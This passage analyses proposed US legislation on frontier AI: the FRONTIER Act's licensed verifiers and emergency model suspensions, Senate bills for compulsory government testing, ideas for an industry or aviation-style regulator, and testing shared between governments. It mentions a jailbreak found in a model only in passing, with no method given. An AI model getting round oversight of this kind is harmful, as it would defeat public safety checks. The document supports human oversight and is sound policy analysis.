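The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would do more than the state laws. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Trahan argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan. The bill would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge, and a developer's duties would depend on its size:

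- **Every developer with a model above 10²⁶ operations** would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards. An outside auditor would check every year whether they had followed it.
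- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation that the government has licensed.

The verifier would judge whether the developer follows its own rules and whether its protections are good enough. It would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would examine internal use as well as public releases. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hold back bad news. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it planned to fix, and the verifier would have seven days to say whether the plan was enough. The public would get a redacted copy of the report. Breaking these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day for each violation.

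These rules would fix two faults in the testing agreements, which let a developer ignore a finding without explanation and don't guarantee that the public hears about it. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that outside evaluation under federal law would build capacity "beyond exec branch scrambles".

The verifiers would have some of the same problems as the private testers that developers hire today. Each developer would choose its own verifier, as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. The bill guards somewhat against lenient grading, since the government could order another assessment to check a verifier's findings and could revoke its licence if the models it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected. But the bill would also shield verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove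 another reason to be careful.

The verifiers would also have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about how many future medical discoveries would justify a small chance of a disaster. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related objection, that the evaluations and audits in a plan from OpenAI rely on methods that "do not yet exist". Much of the verifiers' work would also rely on methods that have yet to be developed.

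The bill also doesn't require anyone outside the company to test a model before release. A developer could launch a new model the day after its six-monthly report. If the verifier then concluded the protections were no longer adequate, it would have to report this within seven days, but the public would already be using the model. CAISI's agreements would therefore still be useful for testing models before release.

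The scheme would take a long time to start. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the first verifier got its licence that October, the largest existing developers would have until October 2028 to hire one. The government could raise the compute and spending thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them, which seems a mistake because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less compute.

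The bill would also take power from the states by barring them from imposing their own requirements on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. Developers would have one set of rules instead of several, but if a later administration stopped enforcing them, states could not write replacements. State attorneys general could still sue under the federal law, which reduces that risk.

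### Rules for an emergency shutdown

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition covers a serious risk that a single incident will kill or badly injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The jailbreak that Amazon found in Fable 5 would probably not have met this definition.

The procedure would be much clearer than it was in June 2026, when Anthropic got a phone call and had 90 minutes to act. The secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. An order would have to describe the danger, set a timetable for complying and state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the government would have to share the information it relied on and justify the order. Congress would get a copy of the order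 within three days.

A first order would last at most 45 days. The secretary could follow it with a final order, which would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. A first order issued on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, whereas the real controls lasted 18 days. Courts generally couldn't review an order until it became final, so a developer could lose six weeks of sales after a hearing run by the same department that ordered the shutdown.

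The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should stop them from using export controls for the same purpose. Officials might still cite a different danger, such as espionage, to get around the rule.

### Bills for compulsory government testing

Other bills would give government testers what the FRONTIER Act leaves out. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill that would require testing of the most advanced models, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* says the bill would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release. An older Senate bill, S. 2938, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would put the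 Department of Energy in charge of testing.

| Bill | Who is covered | Access | Who grades | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Records, staff and systems, for licensed verifiers of the largest developers | Licensed verifiers | Up to $1 million a day per violation; suspension in an emergency |
| Warner's July bill | Developers of models that perform well at dangerous tasks, or could after changes | Weights and technical details, 21 days before release | NSA | At least $100,000 a day for withholding a model |
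| S. 2938 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Code, training data and weights on request | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day for noncompliance |

Warner's definition of a frontier model includes systems that combine several models (U.S. Senate, 2026). This addresses the objection that ordinary thresholds assess each model separately. But "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks is vague, and a developer might not know whether it was covered until officials defined the term more precisely.

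Both Senate bills would remove the developer's power to refuse a test. They would also give the government copies of the weights or access to them, and a theft from the government would be disastrous. Warner's 21-day period includes only 15 working days, fewer than the EU code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. His minimum fine of $100,000 is also low, at less than half a percent of the roughly $27 million that a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in each day. The minimum fine in S. 2938, which Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises, is ten times as high.

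### Where the bills stand

On 29 September 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it by objecting, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. The Senate never voted on the bill, so the objection doesn't show how much support it had. The bill has a different name from Warner's July bill, and its terms may differ too.

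Cruz was also negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two weeks later the Cruz–Klobuchar talks had stalled, and Cruz said a committee could take up a bill only after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

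The House was not moving much faster. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July with three sponsors from each party, went to two committees and had got no further by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill that month and add rules on containing models. Eleven AI bills, possibly including this one, had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On the day the White House accord was signed, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*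 (2026).

Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to start again.

A more modest bill could strengthen the existing agreements. In June the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's proposal to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would make it harder for an administration to close the centre, though the centre would still need access to models to test.

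### An industry body or an aviation-style regulator

Some AI executives have suggested copying an institution from another industry. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA and pay for it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA.

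An AI version could make testing a condition of membership and have its own staff grade the results. If five developers each paid $20 million a year, the body would have ten times CAISI's budget and could afford better staff. It could also update its tests without waiting for Congress.

The main objection is that companies would pay for their own supervisor and would probably help run it. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it doesn't depend much on any one of them. An AI body might have six members, and losing one could cost it a sixth of its income. The companies would have less influence over the body if the government approved its rules and outsiders held a majority on its board. Membership would also have to be compulsory, because otherwise a developer that disliked a result could leave, much as it can decline a government test now.

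Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block unsafe models. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design, and the agency can ground it later. Under a similar system for AI, every developer above the threshold would have to give the government access to its models. Government staff would grade each model and keep any that failed off the market, so the developer would no longer have the final say on release.

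The main objection is that officials could use this power slowly, badly or for political reasons. The dispute over Fable 5 lends some support to that worry. The power would also be technically hard to use, because nobody knows what score on a hacking test makes an AI model safe to release, whereas engineers have decades of experience with how aircraft fail. Even the FAA relies on manufacturers for much of its certification work. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

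The FAA's power to ground an aircraft seems easier to adapt to AI than its power to certify one, because tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is harmless. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders roughly follow the grounding approach. Neither grounding nor certification would be much use against an open-weight model once people had downloaded it.

Executives' support for regulation hasn't produced a regulator. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

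### Testing shared between governments

A developer that wants to satisfy several governments currently has to give each of them access to its model. If ten institutes each needed a week and tested one after another, testing would take ten weeks. They could test at the same time, but the developer would then have to support ten teams and secure each team's access. If the institutes shared the work, the developer could avoid much of this delay or extra work.

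National institutes have already practised testing together. Nine countries and the EU formed an international network in November 2024, and the American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first joint exercise. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model they could use without special access. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. The aim was to compare methods, since two institutes can get different scores from the same model if they word the instructions or mark the answers differently. The American and British institutes have also tested unreleased models together.

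Before one country could rely on another's test results, its officials would need to know which version of the model the testers used, what tools and token budget they gave it, and whether its safeguards were on. They would also need to see the logs, or at least trust the people who checked them. The developer would have to let the institute that ran the tests share its findings.

AI institutes could accept each other's test results without accepting each other's decisions. For example, CAISI could accept UK AISI's finding that a model had taken over a simulated network, while American officials decided for themselves whether to ask for a delay. Under a similar arrangement, EU and US drug regulators have been able since July 2019 to rely on each other's inspections of factories that make human medicines. Each side first spent years assessing the other's inspectors, and each kept the right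 to inspect a factory itself.

Relying on one institute would also spread its mistakes. If every government had used UK AISI's Zero Energy result, the router error would have affected them all. A second institute could repeat a sample of the tests to catch such problems. Sharing results also doesn't help when a developer refuses to provide its model.

Conner noted that it isn't clear whether the White House framework allows a developer to share a model with foreign governments. A company that has given the US government a model for 30 days might reasonably hesitate to give the same model to the UK government, since it can't check the terms and has seen what happened to Anthropic.

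American officials have good reason to worry about leaks, but Chatham House argues that cutting off foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence about AI risks without making the United States better prepared for a global crisis. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the administration should review even the most advanced models through the international network.

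A cautious government could start by sharing test results instead of access to models. If UK AISI tested a model's hacking ability and CAISI tested its knowledge of chemical weapons, each could send the other a report, and neither would need access to the model to repeat the other's tests. The FRONTIER Act does not provide for this, so even if it passed, the two governments would have to agree on the terms themselves.
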